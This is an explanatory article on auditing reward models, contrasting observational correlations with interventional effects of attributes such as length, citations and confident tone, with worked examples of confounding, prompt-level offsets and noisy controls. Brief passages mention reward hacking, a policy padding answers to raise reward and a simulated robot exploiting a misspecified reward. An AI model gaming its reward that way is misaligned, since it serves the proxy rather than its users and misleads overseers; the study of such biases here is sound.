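# Observational correlations and interventional effects in diagnosing reward model biases

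## What is being measured when a reward model is said to favour an attribute?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, meant to measure how good the response is. Developers of language models (the systems behind chatbots) rely on reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model is trained on many such judgements and can then score any answer, including those nobody has judged.

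Researchers often report that reward models are biased towards long answers, answers with citations, confident answers, or answers full of headings and bullet points. These reports rely on two different measurements, which can give conflicting results for the same reward model on the same data.

### Where the scores come from

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the usual recipe. Developers take a language model and attach a small layer that converts its final internal state into a single number. They collect a dataset in which each entry holds a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that a judge preferred. Then they adjust the model until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links scores to preferences:

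P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the reward. If the two scores are equal, the judge is equally likely to prefer either response. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

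That formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no predicted preference. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that even adding a different amount for each prompt would fit the data equally well. A reward of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing 3.2 on a cooking question with 2.7 on a legal one is risky because the gap may come from the questions rather than the responses.

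The labels also don't record the reason for each choice. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) remark in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that even the person who chose may not know the reason. If judges keep picking answers that are both longer and more accurate, the training procedure cannot determine from those pairs alone which property led to the choices.

Developers use reward model scores in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the policy towards responses that scored well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Best-of-n selection does not change the policy. It generates n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) adds a third use, evaluating language models.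 LLM judges, which are ordinary language models instructed to grade answers, now do much of this evaluation, and some of the evidence below comes from them rather than from trained reward models.

### Two readings of one sentence

A reward model might be said to favour long answers, for example. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) makes a version of this claim, using "length bias" to mean that reward models often score long responses highly regardless of how helpful they are. How would one check whether a particular reward model does this?

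One could take a dataset of responses, mark each as long (W = 1) or short (W = 0), and compare the average rewards of the two groups:

E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0]

This is the observational association between length and reward. Researchers who keep length as a number report a regression slope instead, which is also an observational association. The averages are over the audit distribution, the collection of prompts and responses the researcher chose to score.

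Or one could take a single response, make it longer while leaving everything else about it alone, and see how the score moves. Averaged over the dataset, that gives the average treatment effect, or ATE:

E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))]

Y(1) is the response with the attribute and Y(0) is the same response without it. Both answer the same prompt, so any amount the reward model adds for that prompt cancels out in the difference between their rewards.

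The association depends on both the reward model and the dataset. The ATE, also called the interventional effect in this kind of study, describes the reward model itself more closely, although it too is an average over particular responses. "Favours" could refer to either, and papers do not always specify which.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (flattering or over-agreeable behaviour) in Google's Gemini models, found that longer responses received higher sycophancy scores. The rank correlation was 0.178 over 1,200 responses and more than 0.5 within two categories of prompt. The audit is careful to leave open whether judges give higher scores for length itself or long responses really contain more flattery, since praise takes words. In one category the correlation reversed, because the most sycophantic responses there were short and effusive. That rules out a judge that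 responds only to length, but a judge could give extra points for length everywhere and still produce a negative correlation where the most sycophantic responses are short.

### The missing half of every comparison

The same ambiguity is familiar outside AI. Suppose a company offers exercise sessions and health seminars, and a year later the employees who joined are fitter than those who didn't. The programme may have made them fitter, but health-conscious people are more likely to sign up, so the joiners might have been fitter anyway. *Occupational life-style programme over 12 months and changes of metabolic risk profile* raises this concern about its own results from an oil refinery.

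Payne, Kim and colleagues (2024) note in *Outcomes Associated with Participation in the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study* that most of the available evidence on workplace wellness compares participants with non-participants. The Illinois study instead randomly assigned the 4,834 people in its data to treatment and control groups. Random assignment spreads health-conscious people about evenly across both groups, so a later difference in fitness is much easier to attribute to the programme.

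Statisticians describe the problem in terms of potential outcomes. Each employee has two, their fitness if they join the programme and their fitness if they do not. The programme's effect on that employee is the difference between them, but only one of the two ever happens. Comparing joiners with non-joiners uses other people's outcomes in place of the missing ones, which works only if the two groups are otherwise alike. If they are not, the comparison is confounded, meaning that the thing under study occurs together with other things that also affect the outcome.

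For reward models, the response corresponds to the employee, the attribute to the programme, and the reward to fitness. Reber and colleagues give the example of sentiment. If the negative responses in a dataset also have more typos and sloppier formatting, the difference in average reward between positive and negative responses includes the effect of typos and formatting. A researcher could therefore find a large "effect of sentiment" even if sentiment has no effect on the reward.

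Confounding can also arise earlier, when people supply the preference labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other users do. The confounder here is the expertise of the person choosing between answers. A trained reward model takes only the prompt and the response as input, so any confounder in an audit of its scores must be a property of that text. This narrows the search, but a text has many properties that could be confounders.

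Auditors of reward models also have an advantage over health researchers, who cannot observe the same employee going through the same year twice. A reward model can score any text as often as needed, and scoring one version does not affect the score of the next. If someone can write the other version of a text, the auditor has a counterfactual pair, meaning two responses to one prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the attribute under study. The average difference in reward over many such pairs estimates the ATE.

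Writing that other version is hard because people and language models alike tend to change other things while they edit. The intended edit can also be ambiguous. Adding repetition, examples or new facts all make an answer longer, but they are different interventions, so "the effect of length" is not fully defined until the added content is specified. Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable and recommend instructions that spell out the intended change. The choice of content matters for the result because, according to earlier work summarised in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward rises with length when the added words carry real information.

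### Effects on responses that have the attribute and on those that lack it

The ATE averages over all responses, and it can hide a split. Reber and colleagues therefore define two further quantities:

ATT = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0)) | W = 1]

ATU = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0)) | W = 0]

The names are medical: ATT is the average treatment effect on the treated and ATU the effect on the untreated. For length, the ATT concerns the responses that are already long, and asks how much reward they owe to being long, compared with shortened versions of themselves. The ATU concerns the short responses, and asks how much reward they would gain from being lengthened. The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by how common each group is:

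ATE = P(W = 1) × ATT + P(W = 0) × ATU

Shortening long responses and lengthening short ones can have different effects on reward, mostly because long and short responses tend to answer different questions. A request for a detailed travel plan draws long responses, and cutting one down probably removes something the reward model scored. A question about the capital of France draws short responses, and a second paragraph adds little. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a similar example, in which the best level of conciseness is higher for summaries than for creative writing, so the same change can help in one task and hurt in the other. Even for a single question, going from one sentence to five may matter more than going from twenty to twenty-four.

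If length adds 0.8 points to the reward of the long answers (the ATT) but would add nothing to that of the short ones (the ATU), a dataset with equal numbers of each has an ATE of 0.4, which is not the average effect in either group. Reber and colleagues found substantial differences between the ATT and the ATU for some of the reward models and attributes they tested, and they see no general reason to expect the two to match. The choice of which estimate to report therefore matters unless the attribute has about the same effect on all responses.

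### Length, citations and confidence

Length, citations and a confident tone make good test cases because there is an ordinary reason for higher-quality answers to have more of each. Quality here means whatever the reward is supposed to track, such as correctness and helpfulness.

Longer answers tend to be better because covering more of a question takes more words. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), which paired outputs built to differ in quality, the better output was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. In such data, a preference for quality is almost impossible to distinguish from a preference for length. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had LLM judges grade exam answers and found correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 between length and score within a question. Lin rejects the explanation that the judges rewarded length itself, because fuller answers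 were both longer and better. Longer answers are not always better, however. In the training runs of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), longer responses satisfied more of the items that graders were looking for but also made more claims, each with some risk of being wrong.

Citations accompany quality because a writer with a source has a basis for the claim, and a reader can check it. How people judge citations is less clear. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of chatbots that search the web, users tended to choose responses with more citations, and citations that supported the claim had nearly the same regression coefficient (0.29) as irrelevant ones (0.27). The study suggests that the mere presence of citations may sway users. That may be true, but it infers an effect from a correlation, and responses with many citations can differ from the rest in other ways.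 Hou and colleagues adjusted for length and content because citations are so closely related to both, and found that researchers judging scientific answers preferred fewer but more varied citations. The judges and tasks also differed between the two studies, so the adjustment may not be why the sign reversed.

Confidence may be linked to correctness, since someone who knows the answer has less reason to hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) found a weak link in language models. When five models were asked 142 factual questions, their hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%. As a way of telling right answers from wrong ones, hedging scored 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

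A reward model that tracked only correctness would therefore still give confident answers a higher average reward on data like these. Finding out whether the wording itself matters requires changing it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) did this by adding an expression of uncertainty to the start of existing answers. When the correct answer had the hedge added, the reward models' accuracy at ranking answers fell by 22.6% on average. The hedge does not change whether the answer is correct, so the drop cannot come from confident answers being right more often.

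## Why does a regression of reward on an attribute differ from the effect of changing it?

A reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the response, unlike an employee's fitness, which depends partly on things nobody recorded, such as sleep and family history. The same text therefore gets the same score every time, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines. In *Poolwise*, a study of how well reward models select training data, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) reran three reward models on a different type of processor and at a different numerical precision. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher.

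The confounding in an audit must therefore come from how attributes occur together in the sample. If most of the long answers are correct and most of the short ones are wrong, comparing long with short largely means comparing correct with wrong.

### Why attributes occur together

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied rewards learned from preferences between simulated robot movements. They point out that an irrelevant feature can correlate with a relevant one because the two share a cause or because of how the data was collected, and both kinds of correlation also occur in text.

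One shared cause of length and quality is the model that wrote the response. Audit datasets often mix responses from several language models, and a more capable model may write answers that are both longer and better. Length then indicates which model wrote the answer, even if the extra words add nothing to its quality. The prompt can also affect both. A request to explain how vaccines work calls for several paragraphs on a subject where language models are usually accurate, whereas a question about a minor poet's birthplace gets one line, which is often wrong. In a dataset with both kinds of question, length and correctness are correlated even though neither affects the other.

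Filtering can create a correlation where none existed. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of long good, long poor, short good and short poor answers, so length and quality are uncorrelated. If a curator removes the short poor answers, all the remaining short answers are good but only half the long ones are, so length is now correlated with lower quality.

### Splitting the association into two parts

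Potential outcomes make it possible to write down exactly how much of an association comes from the attribute. Take length again, with W = 1 for long responses and W = 0 for short ones. The long responses are already long, so their observed reward is R(Y(1)), and the observed reward of the short ones is R(Y(0)). The association is therefore

E[R(Y(1)) | W = 1] − E[R(Y(0)) | W = 0]

Now subtract and add E[R(Y(0)) | W = 1]. This is the average reward that the long responses would get if someone shortened them and changed nothing else. The total stays the same, but it now falls into two differences:

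association = (E[R(Y(1)) | W = 1] − E[R(Y(0)) | W = 1]) + (E[R(Y(0)) | W = 1] − E[R(Y(0)) | W = 0])

The first bracket is the ATT, the effect of length on the responses that are long. The second compares long responses after shortening with responses that were short to begin with. All of these texts are short, so length cannot explain any difference between the two groups. If the shortened texts still score higher, they must be better in some other way that affects the reward.

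*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a statistics textbook, calls this second term selection bias. The name suits medicine and social policy, where people select their own treatment. Here, authors, prompts and curators determine which responses in the data have the attribute. The textbook shows that random assignment makes the term zero on average, and that without it the term can be arbitrarily large.

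The decomposition is an identity, so it needs no assumption about the form of the reward model. An auditor can compute the total from the observed scores, but can't separate it into its terms from those scores alone. E[R(Y(0)) | W = 1] requires texts that are not in the dataset, or an assumption that stands in for them.

An auditor who wants the ATE needs one more term:

association = ATE + selection bias + P(W = 0) × (ATT − ATU)

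The last part appears when length affects long and short responses differently. In the earlier example with an ATT of 0.8 and an ATU of zero, the association would be 0.8 and the ATE 0.4 even with no selection bias. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) uses "selection bias" to mean the whole difference between the association and the ATE, so it helps to check which definition a paper uses.

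### The omitted-variable formula

The same point has a simpler form if the reward is a sum of separate contributions. Suppose that

R = a + bW + cQ

where W is the attribute, Q is quality, and a is a constant. An auditor who has no measure of quality regresses R on W alone. The slope of that regression is the covariance of W and R divided by the variance of W, and substituting the formula for R gives

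slope = b + c × d, where d = Cov(W, Q) / Var(W)

Here b is the effect of the attribute, which the auditor wants to know. The coefficient c is the change in reward for a one-unit change in quality, and d is the slope from regressing quality on the attribute. If the attribute and the measure of quality are both yes-or-no, d is the share of good answers among responses with the attribute minus the share among those without it.

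The error is the product c × d, so it is zero if the reward model ignores quality (c = 0) or if long and short answers in the dataset are equally good (d = 0). This is a problem for audits because improving a reward model so that it tracks quality more closely raises c, which raises the apparent "length bias" on the same dataset even if the effect of length stays the same.

Quality is rarely the only omitted property. Formatting, tone and spelling may matter too, and each adds its own product to the slope:

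slope = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

Some of these products may be positive and others negative. An auditor can often guess the direction of the error when one property is omitted, but this is much harder with ten.

### An association with the wrong sign

A small example shows how far apart the two measurements can be. Let the reward be

R = 2Q − 0.2L

where Q is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a poor one, and L is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. This reward model mostly tracks quality and slightly penalises length. Suppose that 80% of the long answers in the dataset are good, but only 30% of the short ones. With 100 answers of each length, the scores look like this:

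| Answer | Number | Reward of each |
|---|---|---|
| Long, good | 80 | 1.8 |
| Long, poor | 20 | −0.2 |
| Short, good | 30 | 2.0 |
| Short, poor | 70 | 0.0 |

The long answers average 1.4 and the short ones 0.6. The association between length and reward is therefore +0.8, and an auditor might well report that the reward model has a length bias. Yet long answers score 0.2 less than short ones of the same quality, whether good or poor. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

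If someone shortened the 100 long answers without changing their quality, their average reward would rise from 1.4 to 1.6. The ATT is therefore −0.2, and the selection bias is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. The decomposition adds these to give the slope, −0.2 + 1.0 = 0.8. The omitted-variable formula gives the same result. With b = −0.2, c = 2 and d = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, the slope is −0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Under this reward model, an answer with padding beats the same answer without it only 45% of the time. If the association of +0.8 were an effect, padding would win about 69% of the time, since that is the chance that a judge picks the higher-scoring answer when the gap is +0.8.

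The difference in quality doesn't have to be large to produce the wrong sign. The association is positive whenever 2d exceeds 0.2, which means the share of good answers is more than 10 percentage points higher among long answers than among short ones.

A different reward model, R = 0.6 + 0.8L, ignores quality and adds 0.8 for length. On this dataset it produces the same two averages, 1.4 and 0.6. An auditor who looks only at the averages cannot tell the two reward models apart, even though padding could raise a policy's reward under this one and would lower it under the first.

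### A real effect with no association

The opposite mistake is to find no association and conclude that the attribute has no effect. Let the reward be

R = 2Q + 0.5C

where C is 1 for a confident answer and 0 for any other. This reward model does favour confidence: between two equally good answers, it gives the confident one a 62% chance of winning. Now suppose that 35% of the confident answers in the dataset are good, against 60% of the others. The confident answers average 2 × 0.35 + 0.5 = 1.2. The others average 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The association is exactly zero.

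In this sample, the confident answers lose 0.5 in reward through lower quality and gain 0.5 through their tone. If they were good 40 percentage points less often, instead of 25, the association would be −0.3, and the reward model would appear to penalize confidence.

Confident answers could be worse than hedged ones in an audit dataset, even though the factual questions described earlier showed the opposite, because audit datasets are often not ordinary samples. An auditor who wants to know whether a reward model can detect confident errors may deliberately collect many of them. In such a dataset, a correlation could miss the model's preference for confidence.

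### Pooling answers to different prompts

The calculations so far have treated all rewards as if they were on one scale, but Bradley-Terry training determines rewards only up to an additive constant, which can differ between prompts. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, therefore avoid directly comparing average rewards across prompts.

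A regression that pools prompts compares rewards across prompts. Adding a constant k(x) to every reward for prompt x changes the slope on the attribute W by Cov(W, k(X)) / Var(W), which is zero only if the constants are uncorrelated with the attribute.

Suppose half the answers in the running example are to requests for travel plans and half are to quick factual questions. 90% of the travel answers are long, compared with 10% of the factual ones. As before, 80% of long answers and 30% of short ones are good, for both kinds of prompt. Now add 1 to the reward of every travel answer. Travel answers make up 90% of the long answers and 10% of the short ones, so the long average rises by 0.9 and the short average by 0.1. The association goes from +0.8 to +1.6. Subtracting 1 instead would lower it to 0. All three versions of the reward model give the same reward difference for every pair of answers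 to the same prompt, and nothing in the training data favors one version over another.

Real reward models' scores differ widely between prompts. On HelpSteer2, a public dataset of responses with human ratings, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the share of score variation that lies between prompts rather than among answers to the same prompt. The share ranged from 0.34 to 0.64 across six reward models and was about zero for the human ratings on the same prompts.

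Some of this variation is meaningful, though. Three of the six models learned from numerical ratings instead of pairs, and that kind of training does penalise a shift away from the rated average. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also observes that theory does not require comparisons to be between answers to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would help to determine the constants. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found that the differences between prompts can be useful. When they used the six models to pick the best 30% of responses from the older HelpSteer dataset, subtracting an estimated average for each prompt made the selected responses less helpful, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

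Even a useful difference between prompts shouldn't count toward an estimate of the effect of length, because making an answer longer doesn't change the question it answers. If travel prompts get higher scores because language models are good at travel plans, lengthening a short factual answer won't give it that advantage.

For a single attribute, the pooled slope is a weighted average of two others:

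pooled slope = s × between-prompt slope + (1 − s) × within-prompt slope

The between-prompt slope relates each prompt's average reward to its average length. The within-prompt slope uses only differences among answers to the same prompt. The weight s is the share of the variance in length that lies between prompts, which is 64% in the travel example. *Reward Bias Substitution* derives a version for several attributes and remarks that length plausibly depends heavily on the prompt, because harder prompts get longer answers.

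The two slopes can differ greatly. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) studies a language model rather than a reward model, but the statistical problem is the same. It examines a score computed from internal components that are supposed to detect bias. The researchers had predicted that the score would track answer length, and a correlation of −0.76 across all answers seemed to confirm this. However, the answers came from four groups with different prompts, and average length differed between groups by a factor of up to about 38. Within the groups, the correlation with length was strongly negative in one, near zero in another and positive in a third, so the researchers rejected the length hypothesis.

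### What comparing within prompts repairs

The arbitrary constant k(x) cancels when each response is compared only with other responses to the same prompt. To do this, one can subtract each prompt's average from both the rewards and the lengths before running the regression, or take differences between pairs of responses. This also removes the effect of anything else about the prompt that shifts all its responses equally, such as an easy topic.

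In the travel example this gives +0.8, whichever of the three reward models the auditor started with. That is an improvement on 0 or 1.6, but the effect of length is still −0.2. The long answers to each prompt are still better than the short ones, and comparing within prompts does not correct for this difference in quality. Lin's exam answers showed the same pattern within single questions.

One reason is that answers come from different authors. If a strong model and a weak model both answer every prompt, the strong one may write the longer and better answer each time. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of human votes on a French site where people compare chatbots, includes a coefficient for each language model alongside the differences in length and formatting, so the associations it reports are adjusted for stable differences between the models. Variation among one model's answers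 remains. A model that answers the same question twice may recall more on one attempt, and that attempt is likely to be both longer and better. Removing this too would require measuring quality and adjusting for it, which has its own difficulties.

Comparing answers within prompts also changes how much each prompt counts towards the estimate. A prompt whose answers are all long contributes nothing, while prompts with an even mix of long and short answers contribute most. With a 50–50 mix the variance of a yes-or-no attribute is 0.25, and with a 90–10 mix it is 0.09, so the first prompt gets nearly three times the weight for the same number of answers. If length matters more for some prompts than for others, the estimate will mainly reflect the prompts with a more even mix.

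### More data and different data

A larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from confounding. Reber and colleagues note that the simple difference in averages generally fails to isolate the effect of an attribute even with infinite data. In the running example, 100 long and 100 short answers would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.56 to 1.04 for the association. With 10,000 of each, the interval would shrink to about 0.78 to 0.82. Neither interval contains the true effect of −0.2, but the narrower one looks far more convincing. In one of the simulations in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the bias of an ordinary regression likewise stays at about 0.31 at every sample size.

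The problem also affects the training of rewards. In one task studied by Tien and colleagues, a simulated robot has to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. Nearly all the example movements approached from the front, so the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's was a good stand-in for the distance between them. A reward trained on 52,326 preferences ranked 97.6% of unseen pairs correctly, but it favoured a smaller signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. A robot trained on this reward moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. It succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. The data needed to include movements that ended up behind the head, because the two measures agree in front of it and more movements from there would not have helped.

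Different data can change an association completely while the reward model stays exactly as it was. In the omitted-variable formula, b and c belong to the reward model, but d belongs to the dataset. Here is the reward R = 2Q − 0.2L on four datasets:

| Good answers among long | Good answers among short | Association of length with reward | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | +0.8 | −0.2 |
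| 60% | 50% | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 55% | 55% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 30% | 80% | −1.2 | −0.2 |

Four auditors could report a strong preference for length, no preference, a slight dislike and a strong dislike, all from correct calculations.

Reber and colleagues produced this kind of shift on purpose by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should not affect its reward, but the reward model they tested did penalise typos. As they misspelt more words, the rewards for reviews beginning with a vowel fell further below the rest, so the simple comparison showed a growing "effect" of starting with a vowel.

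Another experiment used real responses from HelpSteer and varied only which ones it included. Each version of the dataset had 5,148 responses, half of them helpful and half complex. The share of complex responses that were helpful rose from half in the first version to all in the last. As it rose, the difference in average reward between helpful and unhelpful responses grew, although the reward model stayed the same. Estimates based on rewriting the responses changed much less.

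*Reward Bias Substitution* defines "linear reliance" as the set of coefficients from regressing reward on a list of attributes. It describes these coefficients as a statistic of the reward model, the chosen attributes and the audit distribution together. The coefficients generally change when the audit distribution does, because real reward models are not exactly weighted sums of the listed attributes. If one were, the regression would recover the same weights on any dataset where the attributes vary separately.

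## Can statistical controls close the gap?

The regression in the running example gave a misleading length effect of +0.8 because it left out quality. An auditor who has a correct quality label for every answer can fix this by comparing long answers with short ones of the same quality. Under the reward R = 2Q − 0.2L, this comparison gives −0.2, the true effect of length.

A regression with controls makes this kind of comparison for several properties at once. The auditor fits

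R = a + bW + c₁X₁ + c₂X₂ + …

where W is the attribute and the Xs are the controls, such as a quality label or a count of headings. The coefficient b estimates how much the reward differs between responses that have the attribute and responses that lack it but match on every control. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) defines a matching causal quantity: the effect of one feature of a text, averaged over combinations of its other features, with weights that the analyst chooses.

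The attribute's regression coefficient equals its interventional effect only under four demanding conditions. The controls must cover everything else that affects the reward and tends to occur with the attribute. Responses with and without the attribute must both occur at every level of the controls, a condition called overlap. No control may be a result of the attribute. Finally, the equation must have the right form. A straight line would be wrong, for example, if extra words raised the reward only up to 300 words.

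An auditor can check overlap by counting and can often spot a wrong functional form by plotting the data, but can't tell from the scores whether an important control is missing.

### Controls in practice

The best-known use of controls in this field is on a leaderboard. Chatbot Arena shows visitors two anonymous chatbots' answers to their question, asks which is better, and ranks the chatbots with a Bradley-Terry regression on the votes. In 2024 it introduced "style control", which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain as adding style differences to that regression:

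P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each chatbot has a strength β, and each z is a difference between the two answers in length, headings, bold text or lists. For length, z is the difference in tokens (words or pieces of words) divided by the total for both answers. A gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. Dividing by the total builds in the assumption that the same gap matters less in longer answers.

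Length had by far the largest style coefficient. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may correlate with substantive quality, as when step-by-step reasoning makes an answer both longer and better. In that case, γ for length includes some of the effect of good reasoning, and the adjusted ranking undervalues chatbots that explain their reasoning.

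Their post cites length-controlled AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark from the same year, as a precedent. In 2025, Arena introduced *sentiment control*, which added emoji counts and five levels of tone to the list of controls, and again warned that the analysis was observational. Arena also found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to "roast" them. A single coefficient for negative tone would average its effect on those requests with its effect on all the others.

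In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, first released in October 2025, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to find the attributes instead of choosing them in advance. For each pair of responses, they computed embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to summarise a text, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses each difference as a combination of a few features. It learned 32 features for each dataset, with about four active for any one pair. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs where the feature was strong.

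The last step was a logistic regression for each feature:

P(first response preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature and ℓ is the difference in word count. On Arena votes, refusing the user's request lowered the predicted win rate by 31 percentage points at equal length, and headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. On the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered the predicted win rate by 34 points.

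Movva and colleagues note in a footnote that they cannot be sure these features causally affect preferences, and the sustainability result shows why that matters. Most of the annotators described themselves as politically left-leaning or centrist, so a general dislike of environmentalism was unlikely to explain the result. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. The annotators may have been rejecting irrelevant answers, and a control for word count does not adjust for relevance.

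They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness might dominate the votes on them and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. This is sensible for studying matters of taste, but it leaves the method with no control for correctness, which an auditor would need for a dataset of factual questions.

*Search Arena* comes closer to measuring quality directly. Over seven weeks in 2025, it collected 12,652 votes on pairs of answers from 13 chatbots. Its Bradley-Terry regression included differences between the two answers, as style control does. The coefficients for length (0.334) and citation count (0.209) were both statistically significant.

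A citation is more useful if the cited page supports the claim, so the researchers checked the citations in about 800 conversations. A language model split each answer into claims, read the cited pages, and marked each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it, or contradicting it. The researchers then included the count of each kind in the regression. The near-equal coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations came from this smaller sample, in which the coefficient for contradicting citations was not significant.

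The check rules out the explanation that users prefer answers with more citations only because those citations support the claims, but it leaves others open. For example, a chatbot whose search turns up more useful pages than the other's can cite more and also has more to say. The "irrelevant" group included invented connections, but also inferences that departed only slightly from the source, and a reader could reasonably find those useful. Any mistakes the language model made in sorting supporting from irrelevant citations would also tend to make the two coefficients more similar. The researchers call the analysis "purely correlational".

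### When the quality labels contain mistakes

Now suppose the auditor in the running example has quality labels that are right only 80% of the time, for both long and short answers. Of the 80 good long answers, 64 get the label "good", and so do 4 of the 20 poor ones, so 94% of the 68 long answers labelled good really are good. Among the short answers, 24 good ones and 14 poor ones get the label, so only 63% of those labelled good really are.

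Long answers are still good more often than short answers with the same label, so comparing answers within a label does not equalize quality as the auditor believes. Among answers labelled good, the gap is 31 percentage points. This adds 2 × 0.31 = 0.62 to the true effect of −0.2, giving an estimate of +0.42. Among answers labelled poor, the gap is 40 points and the estimate is +0.61.

| Share of labels that are right | Estimate among answers labelled good | Estimate among answers labelled poor | One regression on length and label |
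|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.42 | +0.61 | +0.51 |
| 95% | −0.01 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| 100% | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Controlling for labels that are right 80% of the time removes less than a third of the error in the unadjusted estimate of +0.8. The regression gets the sign right only once about 96% of the labels are correct. As with other confounding, collecting more answers with equally unreliable labels doesn't reduce this bias.

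Collecting more labels for each answer can help. If seven people label every answer independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. But people who read the same answer tend to make the same mistakes, so all seven can miss a fluently written error. Seven language models trained on similar text may share even more mistakes.

Mistakes that depend on the attribute can push the estimate the other way. For example, a judge might label half of the poor long answers good because they look thorough, and label everything else correctly. This judge is also right 95% of the time, but 10 of the 90 long answers labelled good are poor, while none of the 30 short ones are. The estimate among answers labelled good becomes −0.42, twice the true penalty, instead of −0.01. An auditor who knows only that the labels are 95% accurate can't tell which of these errors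 to expect.

Quality ratings often come from a language model, which may itself be biased towards long answers. Controlling for quality with these ratings can make a reward model with no length bias appear to penalise length.

### When the attribute and the control rarely come apart

Headings are a good example of weak overlap because writers mostly use them in long answers. Suppose an audit has 100 answers with headings, of which 98 are long, and 100 without, of which 40 are long. To estimate the effect of headings, the auditor controls for length. There are enough long answers to compare, with 98 that have headings and 40 that don't, but only 2 short answers have headings, compared with 60 that don't.

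The evidence about headings in short answers therefore comes from two answers. If both happen to be unusually good, headings will seem to help short answers. Without them, the regression would still return a coefficient, but it would depend on the assumption that headings have the same effect in short answers as in long ones.

That assumption could easily be wrong. Suppose headings add 0.5 to the reward of a long answer but subtract 0.5 from that of a short one, where they look out of place. Since 69% of the answers are long, the average effect over the dataset is 0.69 × 0.5 − 0.31 × 0.5 = 0.19. A regression with one coefficient for headings and one for length gives 0.44, because nearly all the usable comparisons are between long answers. Letting the effect of headings vary with length would fix the form of the equation, but the estimate for short answers would still depend on two examples.

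Weak overlap also makes estimates less precise. In a linear regression with one control, a correlation of ρ between the attribute and the control multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 / (1 − ρ²). To get the same precision as with no correlation, the auditor needs about 1.6 times as many answers at a correlation of 0.6 and more than five times as many at 0.9.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that some properties of good answers, such as completeness and succinctness, rarely occur together. They also tested how such weak overlap affects reward model training. Using UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates responses for truthfulness and for following instructions, they generated preference labels from a known reward that gave truthfulness one quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. They varied how strongly the two ratings correlated in the training data.

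On new pairs with the same correlation as the training data, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% with no correlation to 67.6% at 0.9. On pairs where the two ratings were negatively correlated, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so correlations like these are close to normal for such data. Similarly, a regression in an audit can predict rewards well on data like its own and still misestimate the separate effects of two attributes that usually occur together.

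Auditors sometimes respond by keeping only the region where both kinds of answer occur, such as the long answers in the headings example. This makes the estimated effect of headings more trustworthy, but the estimate applies only to long answers.

### Controlling for a consequence of the attribute

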